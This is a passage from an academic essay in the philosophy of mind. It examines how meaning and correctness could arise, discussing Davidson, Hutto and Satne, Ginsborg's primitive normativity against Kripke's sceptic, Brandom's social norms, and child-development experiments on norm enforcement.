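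Davidson has such a reason. According to the introduction to Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), he held that there is only one kind of thing in the world, that mental and physical events cause one another, and that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. We identify beliefs partly by how reasonably they fit together, and that test has no place in physics. If he is right, we should expect to have trouble explaining thought in physical terms even though nothing non-physical ever came into existence. The problem is more serious for philosophers such as Boghossian and Hattiangadi, who argue that facts about meaning don't supervene on physical facts. On their view, two histories could be physically identical and yet differ in whether anyone in them meant anything.

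Hutto and Satne have tried to describe what Davidson thought we had no words for. In *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), they propose that philosophers stop trying to reduce content and try instead to explain how it arose. A state has content, in their sense, if it represents things as being a certain way and so can be true or false. *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* sets out the obstacle they wanted to remove. Many philosophers think that contentful thought develops through taking part in social practices. But taking part requires intelligence, intelligence requires intentionality (being directed at things in the world), and intentionality requires content, so creatures would need contentful thought in order to acquire it.

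Hutto and Satne reject the last of these requirements. In their view, Malcolm's dog is directed at the cat and the tree, although it doesn't represent the cat as a cat, an animal or something to chase. This explains why it is so hard to say exactly what the dog believes. Evolutionary history determines what its responses are directed at, much as Millikan says, but Hutto and Satne don't think this history gives the dog anything that could be true or false. Creatures like this could attend to the same objects and respond to each other, and so begin the practices from which contentful thought later came.

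A drawback of the proposal is that if the dog represents nothing, it has not made a mistake about where the cat is. At most it has failed to get what it was after, as a hoverfly does when it chases a pebble. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, objects that Hutto and Satne leave no room for a kind of content that cognitive scientists rely on and that need not involve beliefs or desires. If a frog's visual system can misrepresent a pellet, for example, content is older than social practices. *Content, Control and Display*, another reply from 2015, likewise begins with inner representations that guide behaviour, and traces our practice of interpreting each other to the growing complexity of those representations.

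In the reply *Bridging the Gap* (2015), Olivia Sultanescu argues that Hutto and Satne have moved the gap without closing it. An account of content has to specify both which object a thought is about and the aspect under which the thinker represents it, for instance as a cup or as a white thing on the second floor. We may learn from biology which object a creature is directed at. But since a contentless response has no aspect, facts about such responses can't explain how thoughts come to represent objects under aspects. Sultanescu adds that we can't identify the stage at which a child's responses become contentful.

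Hutto and Satne reply that if we had to describe every stage of the change from the inside, we could raise the same worry about each tiny step, as in Zeno's paradoxes of motion. They agree that attempting such a description would be hopeless, but deny that an explanation requires it. They are right that the lack of a precise moment proves little. Nobody can say exactly when a learner becomes a competent driver, yet we understand how lessons and practice produce one. Sultanescu answers that becoming a thinker brings a new kind of mind, not just another ability. Her point about aspects is stronger. Hutto and Satne think that shared practices supply the aspects, so they need to show how creatures without any aspects could create such a practice.

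Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Continuity skepticism in doubt*, sketch an account that they say leaves no gap between simpler minds and contentful thought. Elsewhere they propose to draw on anthropology and developmental psychology for the details. *From Deed to Word* avoids the problem by denying that contentful thought differs in kind from simpler minds, and treats practices that involve content as just a further extension of action.

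### Incomplete or false?

Someone can say correctly what checkmate is without knowing how people invented chess. Martínez Moreno and Heras Escribano similarly distinguish explaining what content consists in from explaining how it arose. They use this distinction to defend McDowell and Robert Brandom, another philosopher who connects content with social practices. They argue that Hutto and Satne criticise the two philosophers for failing to explain how content arose, which neither had set out to do. If Davidson is also explaining only what thought consists in, then not explaining how it arose makes his theory incomplete but not false.

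The charge does not show that Davidson's theory makes it impossible for thought to begin. The theory would do so if it required a child to have the concept of error before she could take part in the conversations that give it to her. But Davidson says only that belief, language and the concept of error depend on one another, so a child could acquire them together. The two halves of a stone arch also depend on each other, and masons support both until the last stone is in place. Davidson accepts that infants and animals react to each other's reactions before they can think. Such exchanges might support a child in a similar way while she acquires thought, though Davidson has not shown that they do and Satne has not ruled it out.

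Davidson's theory is more vulnerable in what it implies about infants and animals. If a child who can't yet talk already checks what she has done and corrects it, then he has asked too much of thinkers, and no distinction between two kinds of explanation will help him. Hutto and Satne suggest a weaker version of his view that would reduce this risk. It requires a thinker to be familiar with the possibility of other perspectives, true or false, on a shared world, but not to have concepts of belief and truth. They also point out that Davidson's arguments show at most that learning a language is one way to gain this familiarity.

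## Can a sense of what fits come before grasping a rule?

Hannah Ginsborg requires less of a beginner than Davidson does. On her view, a child can take what she is doing to fit what came before, even if she has no rule to follow and lacks the concept of a mistake. Ginsborg argues that this attitude, combined with the dispositions that dispositionalists rely on, amounts to meaning something by a word.

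### Why 42 belongs after 40

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, Ginsborg imagines a child who can recite the numerals well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. After 40, she confidently says 42. Someone asks whether she should have said 43.

If the child learned by doing a string of addition problems, she can answer that she was adding two, and that 40 and two make 42. But she may have learned by listening to other people recite "2, 4, 6, 8" and joining in, much as children learn to count by ones. They memorise the numbers up to 19 and the names of the tens, and at some point they can carry on without relying on memory alone. A child who learned to count by twos this way might not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" or know what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. Ginsborg finds it plausible that the child would still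 be surprised by the suggestion of 43, and would insist that 42 "came next" or "belonged" after 40.

Ginsborg takes this insistence at face value, as a claim that 42 is what the child ought to say given what she has said so far. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity. It depends on the numbers the child has already recited, since 42 would not fit after 30, 35, 40, but not on her recognising a rule that those numbers illustrate. Ginsborg gives a similar example with Cuisenaire rods, wooden rods of lengths proportional to the numbers one to ten. A child who has laid out the two, four, six and eight rods may be sure that the ten comes next without having noticed that each rod is two units longer than the last.

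Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, finds the same idea in Wittgenstein. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil learning to add two reaches 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher tells him to look at how he began the series, without mentioning what "+2" means. Wittgenstein also describes people who continue a pattern of dots and dashes, or who clap whenever someone else claps. He says there is something they ought to do next, although nobody has given them a rule in words. Ginsborg concludes that, for Wittgenstein, learners must know how to go on in this sense before they can grasp any rules or meanings.

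### What the parrot lacks

If a parrot has learned to say "green" from objects that were all green, opaque and inedible, it will typically also say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. According to Ginsborg, its training explains why it says "green" and not "grün", while an inborn tendency explains why it extends the word to all green things and not just to opaque, inedible ones.

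Ginsborg explains the child's counting and sorting in the same way. The child can recite numbers because she was taught to, but she goes from 40 to 42 because of human nature. We can imagine a child with different tendencies, who learns to use "green" as we do except that he withholds it from green spoons and applies it to blue ones. But Ginsborg thinks that no training short of explicit instructions could get a normal child to do this.

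Ginsborg holds that the child takes 42 to be appropriate because her natural tendencies lead her to say it, so her sense of fit does not explain why she says it. The parrot has similar tendencies, but it doesn't take its responses to be appropriate.

Ginsborg considers two rival descriptions of the child. On the first, what looks like a sense of fit is only a feeling, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval, and the child is a more refined parrot. On the second, the child has grasped the add-two rule but can't put it into words. Ginsborg admits she can't definitively rule out either description. She rejects them mainly because she thinks neither leads to a satisfactory answer to Kripke, but she also argues that neither explains how sorting could help a child acquire a concept. Sorting can't give the child the concept green if she needs that concept to sort, and if she merely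 picks up a parrot's reactions, it is unclear why they would bring her closer to it. But if the child comes to see the green things as belonging together, she is catching on to what they have in common.

This argument is less effective against the first description than against the second. A parrot-like ability to pick out green things could help a child acquire the concept if she had other abilities that parrots lack, such as noticing what the things in her box have in common. Ginsborg uses an undemanding notion of a concept, on which a child who reliably sorts green things, with the sense that each one belongs, needs no further step to have the concept green. Sorting can then be a way of acquiring the concept, because the child can begin to sort before she has it.

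### Forgetting to carry

Kripke assumes that Jones can be confident that she ought to say 125 only if she knows that she has always meant plus. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* rejects this assumption. Ginsborg argues that Jones can rightly say that 125 fits her earlier answers to "plus" questions whatever she meant when she gave them, just as 42 fits after 40. Ginsborg then uses this idea to say what meaning addition is:

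To mean addition by "plus" is to be reliably disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum, and to take each answer as appropriate given earlier uses of "plus".

The first half of this is the simple dispositional theory. Of Kripke's three objections to that theory, Ginsborg tries to answer only the one about normativity, and she assumes that dispositionalists can deal with the other two, finitude and error. Her own objection is that bare dispositions give us nothing to call a mistake. Salt that fails to dissolve in saturated water, for example, hasn't done anything wrong.

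Suppose Jones forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115. Like the salt, she has failed to do what she was disposed to do. She has also failed to do what she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make sense of the idea that she made a mistake.

When Jones says 115, however, she probably thinks that it fits. Ginsborg must therefore mean the answer that Jones would have taken to be appropriate if nothing had interfered. An advantage of this reading is that an answer can seem right to Jones at the time without being right. But the account then depends on separating her dispositions from whatever interferes with them, which was the hard part of the error problem. Smith, who never carries, is disposed to say that 19 + 19 is 28. If she is also disposed to feel that 28 fits, then on Ginsborg's account she seems to mean an operation for which 28 is the correct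 answer. The sense of fit allows us to say that Smith's answers are subject to a standard, but it does not make addition the standard.

Ginsborg could still say that something is amiss with Smith's answer. Ginsborg distinguishes between fitting earlier uses and being correct given what the speaker means. Suppose someone means quus without realising it, and all the sums she has met so far involved numbers below 57. For her, 5 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, but 125 is still the answer that fits the earlier sums. Miller (2024), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, notes that Ginsborg counts the uses a speaker has observed, including those of parents and teachers, among the earlier uses. So Smith's 28 might similarly be correct by her own standard and yet not fit the sums she saw her teachers do.

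### Appropriate, but not yet correct

Ginsborg explains whether a use of a word is correct by what the word means, and she explains meaning partly by the speaker's sense that their uses of the word are appropriate. Her account would be circular if "appropriate" already meant "correct".

She therefore gives the word a weaker sense. A child who takes 42 to be appropriate has to deny that 43 is appropriate, but she doesn't have to think that another child who says 43 is making a mistake. For all she knows, the other child is saying a word at random. To regard the 43 as a mistake, she has to assume more, for example that the other child is following the add-two rule or is also disposed to regard 42 as appropriate. In *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, Ginsborg (2012) says that her "ought" contrasts with "not ought" rather than with "ought not".

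With this distinction, Ginsborg can separate Satne's two cases. In the first, John has been adding correctly and then says 171. He is disposed to regard 181 as the appropriate answer, so he has misapplied the concept of addition. In the second, John answers at random and isn't disposed to regard any answer as more appropriate than another. If he happens to say 171, his answer doesn't fit, but he hasn't gone against anything he was disposed to find fitting, so he has made no mistake in adding.

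### Reacting to "slab" and understanding it

Ginsborg thinks that a speaker needs the sense of fit, even if it doesn't cause the response, in order to understand a word and not merely react to it. She adapts an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" or "Beam!" and an assistant brings the right kind of stone. In her version the assistant also lifts the tarpaulins off new deliveries and says "Slab" when he finds a slab. If he did all this under hypnosis, we could infer from his saying "Slab" that there was a slab under the tarpaulin, as we can infer fire from smoke, but intuitively he wouldn't mean anything by it. Ginsborg argues that he would understand the word if he also heard the builder's shout as calling for a slab and took "Slab" to be an appropriate thing to say when he found one.

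A dispositionalist could reply that an ordinary assistant can know he is using the word correctly without any primitive sense of fit. He means slab by "slab" and can see that the stone is a slab, so he can work out that what he says is true. Ginsborg answers that someone who knows only a few words can't draw this conclusion explicitly, because he has no sentence for saying what "slab" means. If he draws it only implicitly, by being disposed to say "Slab" when he sees slabs, then taking himself to be right is nothing more than saying "Slab".

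This shows that bare dispositions don't include the attitude Ginsborg describes, but it doesn't show that understanding requires that attitude. The hypnotised assistant also can't ask for a slab himself, refuse to fetch one, or find the order odd when there are no slabs left. A dispositionalist could say that we deny him understanding because he can do so little with the word. In a note, Ginsborg imagines giving the assistant more abilities, such as saying "Sorry, I meant block" when he has called a block a slab and then looked again. She finds it hard to see how more dispositions to make sounds could help if the simpler ones don't amount to meaning. But dispositions that don't amount to meaning individually might do so together. An assistant who looks again and corrects himself has begun to behave like someone who responds to a standard.

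Ginsborg also expects the sense of fit to show in what people do. The counting child resists when someone proposes 43, and we don't expect the parrot to object if its trainer says "blue". Moreover, Ginsborg denies only that the sense of fit explains the child's saying 42. It could still explain what she does after a slip. Suppose she says 43 while looking out of the window, notices that it doesn't fit, and changes it to 42. Her noticing would be an evaluation of what she had said, and she could make it without knowing any rule. Ginsborg doesn't develop this idea, but it suggests how self-correction could begin before a child is capable of articulated thought. (Whether the child must consciously experience the fit is a separate question.)

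However, the child's sense of fit comes from the same tendencies as her answers. It can help her catch a slip, because a slip departs from those tendencies. But if the tendencies themselves lead her to 43, she will find 43 fitting and not correct it.

### The child who prefers 43

Suppose a second child goes on from 40 to 43, and is just as sure that 43 belongs there. Ginsborg denies that the two children's claims are equally legitimate, though neither child can cite a rule and siding with the first may seem arbitrary. It strikes us that 42 is appropriate and 43 isn't, and she holds that this intuition outweighs the theoretical thought that the claims are equally legitimate. She compares this to the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument in ethics that we can be committed to the principle that every human being deserves equal consideration without having neutral premises that would persuade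 someone with a different outlook.

Ginsborg's example of a mathematical prodigy is harder to accept. A tester asks a child to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, and the child says 30, 32, 126, 128. The tester suspects that she is guessing at random, but the numbers are the neighbours, one below and one above, of the Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 31 and 127). Most people would probably say that the child had continued the series in an unusual but legitimate way. Ginsborg maintains that the child isn't going on as she ought in the primitive sense. The child has to explain to the tester why 30 fits, whereas a child who says 10 doesn't have to explain her answer. If the prodigy had no inclination to say 10, we could even conclude that her mathematical abilities were defective in some way.

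Ginsborg may be right about who has to explain herself. But the fact that most of us need an explanation of 30 and not of 10 may only reflect what human beings find obvious. Ginsborg says explicitly that she is claiming more. On her view, people are disposed to take 42 to be appropriate and are also right to do so.

Ginsborg (2024), in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein*, relates this claim to an unusual reading of Kripke's puzzle. On this reading, the puzzle starts from a worry about knowledge, namely that if Jones can't know that 125 conforms to her earlier uses of the word, she is going on blindly and doesn't understand it. Ginsborg answers that Jones can know how to go on without appealing to what the word means.

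Miller defends the usual reading, on which the sceptic's argument doesn't rely on the limits of human knowledge. Tana (2024), in a critical notice of *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, complains that the sceptic has at least given an argument, while Ginsborg merely asserts that the sceptic is wrong. Ginsborg's idea of fit comes from Kant's account of beauty, on which people who find a thing beautiful claim that everyone ought to agree, although they can't support the claim with a concept or criterion. Tana objects that Kant didn't count such judgements as knowledge.

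But Tana also notices a difficulty for Miller, who holds that a person can sometimes answer a sceptic by citing something she knows without inferring it from anything else. If Miller allows this kind of answer in general, he needs a special reason to reject it when Ginsborg says that we just know that 42 comes next.

### Whose earlier uses?

Miller tries to supply such reasons in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*. He argues that Jones can't know what fits her earlier uses of "+" unless she knows what those uses were, and hardly anyone could list even the sums they did in the past 24 hours. But Jones may not need a list. A listener can often hear that a note in a tune is wrong without being able to name the notes before it.

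Miller also points out that two competent speakers will have seen different sums, and asks how 125 could fit both histories. The same next step can fit different sets of examples. One child may have learned "green" from leaves and frogs and another from bottles and paint, and calling a spoon "green" can fit what each has learned.

Miller's last objection concerns histories that contain errors. A real child is quite likely to have counted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on up to 40. Miller doubts that 42 can fit this series if it fits the flawless one. He thinks that ignoring the 15 as a mistake would mean judging the series by the add-two rule, which Ginsborg can't yet use.

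Ginsborg could answer that 15 did not fit what came before it. After 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, the fitting number was 16, and someone who knows no rule can sense this as easily as they can sense that 42 comes after 40. We could then set the 15 aside without mentioning a rule or a meaning. This works for an isolated slip in an otherwise regular series, but not if the errors are themselves regular, or so common that no pattern stands out, because then it is unclear what would fit the earlier uses.

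### Does the sense of fit settle which rule it is?

Many functions agree with all the answers Jones has given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this still seems true if we add that she ought, in Ginsborg's sense, to have given those answers. For example, nothing Jones finds fitting seems to rule out a function that differs from plus only for numbers too long to read.

In her 2011 paper, Ginsborg says that Jones is disposed to give, and to find fitting, infinitely many answers, one for each possible "plus" question. But the finitude objection is that Jones has no such disposition. Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, finds Ginsborg's response to that objection inadequate. He also argues that her view threatens to collapse either into reductive dispositionalism or into the non-reductionism of philosophers such as Stroud and McDowell, and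 that she gives no reason to prefer her view to theirs.

The collapse might happen because Ginsborg holds that a speaker's dispositions determine which meaning a word has for her, while the sense of fit makes the word meaningful to her at all. The dispositions then have to rule out quus by themselves, as they did on the simple theory. Ginsborg could instead say that Jones means plus because the sum is the fitting answer even for unreadable numbers, whatever Jones is disposed to say. But then facts about what fits would determine what Jones means, much as the non-reductionist's irreducible facts about meaning do. Ginsborg would also have to withdraw her claim that someone disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57, and to find that answer fitting, means quus.

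Like a dispositionalist, she could accept some indeterminacy about impossibly long sums. But that wouldn't help with Smith, whose dispositions go wrong on everyday sums.

### People who can give reasons

Most adults work out 1,091 + 2,906 column by column and accept 3,997 because of how they reached it, not because they immediately sense that it fits. Ginsborg could apply her account to the steps, since someone may just find it fitting to say "seven" after "one and six". But an adult can usually also explain why she carries, and her understanding of the reason seems to affect what she writes.

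Kripke expresses this thought by saying that what Jones means by "+" tells her what to answer. Ginsborg denies that meanings guide us in this way. She finds it implausible that ordinary speakers take themselves to be guided like this when they call something a table. She also thinks the idea leads to a regress, because nothing could tell Jones what to say unless she already understood it. Miller thinks Ginsborg is wrong to reject guidance, but he also holds that people apply some rules directly, without inferring what the rules require. The two therefore agree that guidance can't always mean consulting an instruction.

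In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, Ginsborg accepts that adults follow rules and cite them to justify their answers, but she argues that they can do so only because they can take some responses to be appropriate without a rule. She limits her account to words that people can learn in the way children learn a first language. Someone who stipulates that "\*" stands for quaddition will answer 5 to 68 \* 57, but won't feel that 5 fits their earlier answers. For that person, meaning quaddition consists in having made the stipulation and perhaps being disposed to stick to it. This exception does little harm to Ginsborg's theory if people make their stipulations in words they learned naturally. But it means that the theory covers only part of what adults mean, and needs a separate account of how they get from a sense of fit to giving reasons.

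### The thought that this is appropriate

A child who takes 42 to be appropriate seems to have the thought that this is appropriate. Kripke's sceptic could ask what she means by "appropriate", and whether she might mean "quappropriate" instead. Ginsborg replies that the child isn't following an earlier instruction to say whatever is appropriate, so it doesn't matter what she meant by the word in the past. Ginsborg also thinks the child doesn't need to have used any word for appropriateness, because having that concept, unlike the concept green, doesn't depend on being able to go on from earlier uses of a word.

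The reply may stop the regress, but Ginsborg concedes that it doesn't explain in simpler terms what it is for a speaker to take her responses to be appropriate. Her account of meaning relies partly on that attitude, which limits how far it can close the explanatory gap. Satne could still ask how children come to have the idea that something is appropriate, and how creatures with that idea evolved from creatures that, like the parrot, have only the dispositions.

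According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginsborg thinks explanation has to stop somewhere, and that it should stop at the basic normative inclinations distinctive of human beings rather than at meaning itself. The entry compares her with Brandom, who also explains meaning in terms of norms but thinks they come from society, because people treat one another as committed to some things and entitled to others. Ginsborg thinks the norms are natural, so 42 can fit after 40 even if nobody is there to approve it.

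## Can correction by other people supply the standard?

Unlike Ginsborg, philosophers who give a social account of norms hold that a performance is right or wrong only because people treat it as right or wrong. Brandom defends such an account in *Making It Explicit* (1994), as John Haugeland did in a 1990 paper. Satne thinks Brandom's version requires too much of beginners, and she proposes a simpler kind of social correction that even an infant could respond to.

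### Punishment with and without sticks

Brandom wants to avoid the regress that arises if every rule needs an instruction for applying it, without treating rule-following as mere regular behaviour. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) explains his alternative, that the most basic norms are implicit in practice. Someone knows how to ride a bicycle or apply a concept if she can in practice tell correct ways of doing it from incorrect ones, even if she can't put the difference into words.

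Brandom develops a thought experiment of Haugeland's to show how such norms could begin. Early hominids, who have no concepts, beat each other with sticks for doing things they object to. A hominid who beats another for an act treats that act as incorrect, and Brandom thinks that acts become correct or incorrect by being treated in ways like this. People who have a language also treat each other as committed and entitled to claims. If Ann says that a cup is green, she is committed to its being coloured, and her listeners may stop treating her as entitled to her claim when they notice a green lampshade.

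Brandom doesn't equate correctness with the community's verdict. *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* (Marchettoni, 2014) gives two of his reasons. First, a community doesn't judge as a single body, and its members often disagree. Second, leaving the verdict to experts already presupposes a normative notion, because an expert is someone with the authority to judge, and authority is normative.

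However, treating a performance as incorrect may just be a disposition to punish it. Marchettoni imagines a stream of cars whose drivers express disapproval by honking. We could list what makes each driver honk, such as another driver trying to overtake her. The list would cover every driver's assessments without containing a word like "wrong".

Brandom has two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that punishing someone means harming him, and harm is itself a normative notion. Marchettoni answers that we need this notion to call the hooting a punishment, but not to find out what triggers it. Brandom's second reply is that some punishments only change what a person may do. A community might punish an offender by forbidding him to attend its weekly festival. Marchettoni answers that we should expect such a ban to change how people behave. They might be disposed to turn the offender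 away at the gate, and we could add that disposition to the list.

If sanctions are only dispositions, they face Kripke's problem again. Salis describes an example of Hattiangadi's in which John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in certain circumstances and later does. Her punishment fits both his having broken a commitment to say "that's not blue" and his having broken a commitment to say "that's not grue", where "grue" is an artificial colour word that philosophers use to make puzzles like quus. Emma can't settle which commitment he broke by thinking about what she meant, because Brandom's hominids don't yet have thoughts with content. And if we settle it by describing the hominids in our own normative language, their norms depend on ours.

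Salis replies that Hattiangadi asks her question from outside the practice. John and Emma have expectations of each other and act in light of them, so each already knows what the punishment was for. This is plausible for two people who can talk, but Hattiangadi asked how creatures without thoughts could know it. Salis holds that practices are normative at every level, and that nobody has to explain norms in other terms. This puts Brandom close to Miller and Verheggen, who also refuse to explain meaning in simpler terms. Satne would then object that this view, like Davidson's, gives no account of how the practice began.

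### Learning from a frown

*Interaction and self-correction* accepts that people learn standards by responding to each other, but not that they must begin by exchanging claims. Satne defines sensitivity to correction as a disposition to change how one applies a concept in light of others' consent and dissent in face-to-face encounters. Suppose again that a toddler points at a horse and says "dog". Her behaviour is directed at the horse. She sees her father frown and takes in his disapproval without forming any belief about what he believes. Then she stops saying "dog" and tries something else.

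These steps correspond to performing, evaluating and modifying, though Satne says that at first evaluating one's conduct just means modifying it in response to approval or disapproval. She thinks this is enough to distinguish misapplying a concept from not applying it. The toddler who changes her word has misapplied a concept, even if it is a thin one with blurry boundaries, whereas a baby who babbles "dog" and carries on however people react has not applied the concept at all.

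Satne bases this account on work in phenomenology and developmental psychology that holds that newborns already respond to the emotions in people's faces, without inferring them. The philosopher Max Scheler wrote that we perceive shame in a blush and joy in laughter. Between 6 and 18 months (researchers disagree about when), infants begin to attend to objects together with adults, and to check an adult's gaze when they are unsure about an object. Satne thinks that children learn language in exchanges of this kind.

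With practice, a child starts to correct herself when nobody is there to disapprove. She can imagine how others would react, and eventually she understands that other people have different perspectives and that she can be wrong. Satne stresses that this understanding comes last, after the child has begun adjusting to what others expect.

### Is a smile any better than a seed?

Satne's capacity is a disposition to evaluate and change what other dispositions produce. That makes it look like the second-order dispositions she had rejected because they lead to a regress if they are learned and go unexplained if they are not.

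She avoids the regress by saying that infants are born able to recognise emotions in faces. But she then has to answer the question she put to her opponents, whether the unlearned disposition is merely causal. If it is, the toddler's reactions fit several standards. The toddler may be learning to say "dog" of dogs, of dogs and foxes, or of whatever makes her father smile.

Satne would deny that the reaction is merely causal, since the child perceives the frown as disapproval. She says in a note that children directly perceive positive and negative emotions, and that their understanding of assessments can build on this. But the child can see that her father is displeased without knowing what displeased him. He might have frowned because she shouted, or because she had jam on her hands.

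A better reply is that the father supplies the standard. He has the concept dog and frowns when his daughter misapplies it, so we can say which concept she is learning without finding it in her dispositions. This gives Satne an advantage over theories based only on the individual. But it doesn't help explain how concepts evolved, because the first creatures to correct one another had no teacher who already had concepts. Hattiangadi's question about Emma and John arises again for those creatures.

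The father also resembles the parrot's trainer, who rewarded right answers with seeds. If the toddler only repeats what earns a smile, Satne's account doesn't distinguish the toddler from the parrot. The difference would be that the toddler cares about the standard even when no smile will follow. Satne cites research in which young children correct other people.

### Protesting against a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught made-up games to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one game, an adult fitted a stick to a small piece of wood and used this bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated that as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet named Max arrived, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

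In the control condition, the adult showed the child both actions without naming either or calling one a mistake. Max then said only that he would show the child something, and tipped the board as before. Each child did two tasks of each kind. If children simply disliked seeing the board tipped, they should have protested equally in both conditions.

The three-year-olds, but not the two-year-olds, used normative language such as "It does not go like this!" significantly more often when Max had made a mistake. When the researchers also counted commands such as "Take the stick!", the children protested more at mistakes, and age made no significant difference.

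Because the children in this experiment's control condition had never learned a rule, Rakoczy and colleagues ran another experiment in which all the children learned the game and only Max's announcement varied. A block that was half red and half blue served as a die, and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only when blue came up. Max said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and then ignored the game and built with the blocks.

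Another 24 three-year-olds protested far more when Max had said he would dax. The announcement accounted for about half of the relevant variation in normative protest, and about 70% when the researchers included commands. With simpler games, 24 two-year-olds also protested more at mistakes, but they used normative language too rarely for the researchers to analyse it. Satne cites other work by Tomasello and colleagues for the claim that children at two assess behaviour by norms and teach those norms to others. The experiments above support the claim more clearly for three-year-olds.

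Schmidt and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Enforce Social Norms*, point out that the games were solitary, so Max's mistakes didn't spoil anyone's turn. Later studies used the same method. In one, children who had agreed with an adult that a wooden block was soap objected when a puppet pretended to eat it. When the block became a sandwich in another game, they objected to its use as soap. In another study, three-year-olds enforced the rules of games only on members of their own group, such as people who spoke their language, but they objected to harmful acts by anyone. These differences are hard to explain if the children just disliked certain movements.

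### Other reasons to protest

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, doubt that the protests show an understanding of social norms. A child might object because Max has disobeyed the adult, because he seems unable to play and needs help, or because he said one thing and did another. One later study addressed the last possibility by using the table where Max acted, rather than an announcement, to indicate which game he was playing. Three-year-olds still protested. But Brandl and colleagues judge that the adult's authority could have influenced the results of most of the studies, including that one. An exception is a study in which children protested when a puppet violated someone's property rights.

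Brandl and colleagues also mention a 2012 study by Kenward, in which children aged three to five objected more to a puppet that polished jewels with a black marker than to one that sorted jewels by the wrong colours. Polishing with a marker is a foolish way to clean jewels regardless of convention, which is a problem for anyone who uses protest to measure children's grasp of conventions. But a child who objects to the marker may still be responding to a standard, namely whether the method works.

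*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation, that children protest because the puppet's action is unfamiliar and they expect to miss out on approval or a warm feeling. On this view, children have learned by 18 to 36 months that "no", "stop" and "must" are "pushy words", which tend to change what other people do. A child who tells Max that he must use the stick would then be trying to make the world familiar again rather than stating a rule.

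This leaner explanation can account for many of the results, since a child who has just learned to dax with a bat will expect someone who says they will dax to use one. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests making the right and wrong actions equally familiar to the children, or rewarding them for doing the opposite of what the adult did. If the children still protested against the wrong action, the leaner explanation would have difficulty explaining why.

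Protesting doesn't seem to make children popular, even if they do it to win approval. *How to Dax?* used the daxing game with preschoolers and asked them how much they liked playing with each of the other participants from their kindergarten. Children's standing with their peers was related to how helpful and kind they were, but not to how much they enforced norms. Children who protest might still hope for approval from the adult who taught them the game.

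Even if the children understand the rules, the experiments don't directly test sensitivity to correction, because they measure whether a child corrects someone else. Satne's definition concerns whether a child changes her own behaviour when others disapprove. Satne also places the beginnings of that capacity in early infancy, long before the age of the youngest children in these studies.

### Picking up a standard without a teacher

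Satne also relies on work by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. She reports that infants who merely watch an adult do something treat what they learn as tied to that situation, whereas infants whom an adult addresses and shows the object apply what they learn to all similar cases. To explain this, Csibra and Gergely propose that humans evolved to assume that what someone teaches them is general, which they call natural pedagogy. When an adult shows a child how to use a cup, the child learns something about cups, not just about what this adult likes to do with this one.

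By the age of three, however, children can generalise without being taught. Schmidt and Tomasello describe a 2011 study in which an adult used an unfamiliar object confidently, as if she knew what it was for, without instructing the child or using words like "should". When a puppet then used the object differently, three-year-olds corrected it, often in normative language. They didn't correct it if the adult had only been exploring the object. *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes a later study in which three-year-olds inferred rules where none existed.

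These results don't contradict Csibra and Gergely's claim about infants. But the children took the adult's use of the unfamiliar object as a standard, although she had not approved or disapproved of anything they did with it. Satne could say that the children had learned from earlier exchanges with adults to look for standards. If so, sensitivity to correction may explain how children begin to recognise standards, but not how they acquire each one.

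### When the corrector is wrong

Suppose the toddler correctly calls a fox "fox", and her father mistakenly corrects her to "dog". If she changes her word, she has shown sensitivity to correction but ended up with the wrong answer. For the stage at which evaluating just is adjusting to approval, Satne has no way to say that the child should have kept saying "fox". Satne could say that the father is wrong by the standard of other speakers, and that further corrections will lead the child back to "fox". That is a sensible account of how children recover from bad teaching, but when the child changes her word, she is responding to her father and not to the difference between foxes and dogs.

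By three, children don't simply give in to whoever objects. In a 2013 study by Schmidt and others, included in a survey by Brandl and colleagues, a judge objected, without justification, to someone's keeping an object or playing a game in the usual way. Three-year-olds contradicted the judge with remarks such as "Yes, you may play with it". A child who only wanted to avoid disapproval would have had little reason to speak up. But the children might have been siding with the adult who taught them the game, so the study doesn't rule out deference to a different authority.

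The harder case is when everybody is wrong. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes how Haugeland came to see this as fatal to purely social accounts of objectivity. If everyone in a community greets people by bowing, then bowing is the proper greeting and they can't all be mistaken about it, but they could all be mistaken about whether an animal on a distant hill is a deer.

In *Having Thought*, Haugeland tries to explain this second kind of mistake. Someone sees a deer on the hill, walks towards it, and finds a cow. Neither observation shows that the other is wrong. They conflict only because she is committed to the principle that deer don't turn into cows. If she looks several more times and sees a cow each time, the later observations together count against the first. The whole village could discover its mistake this way, even if everyone had approved of calling the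 animal a deer.

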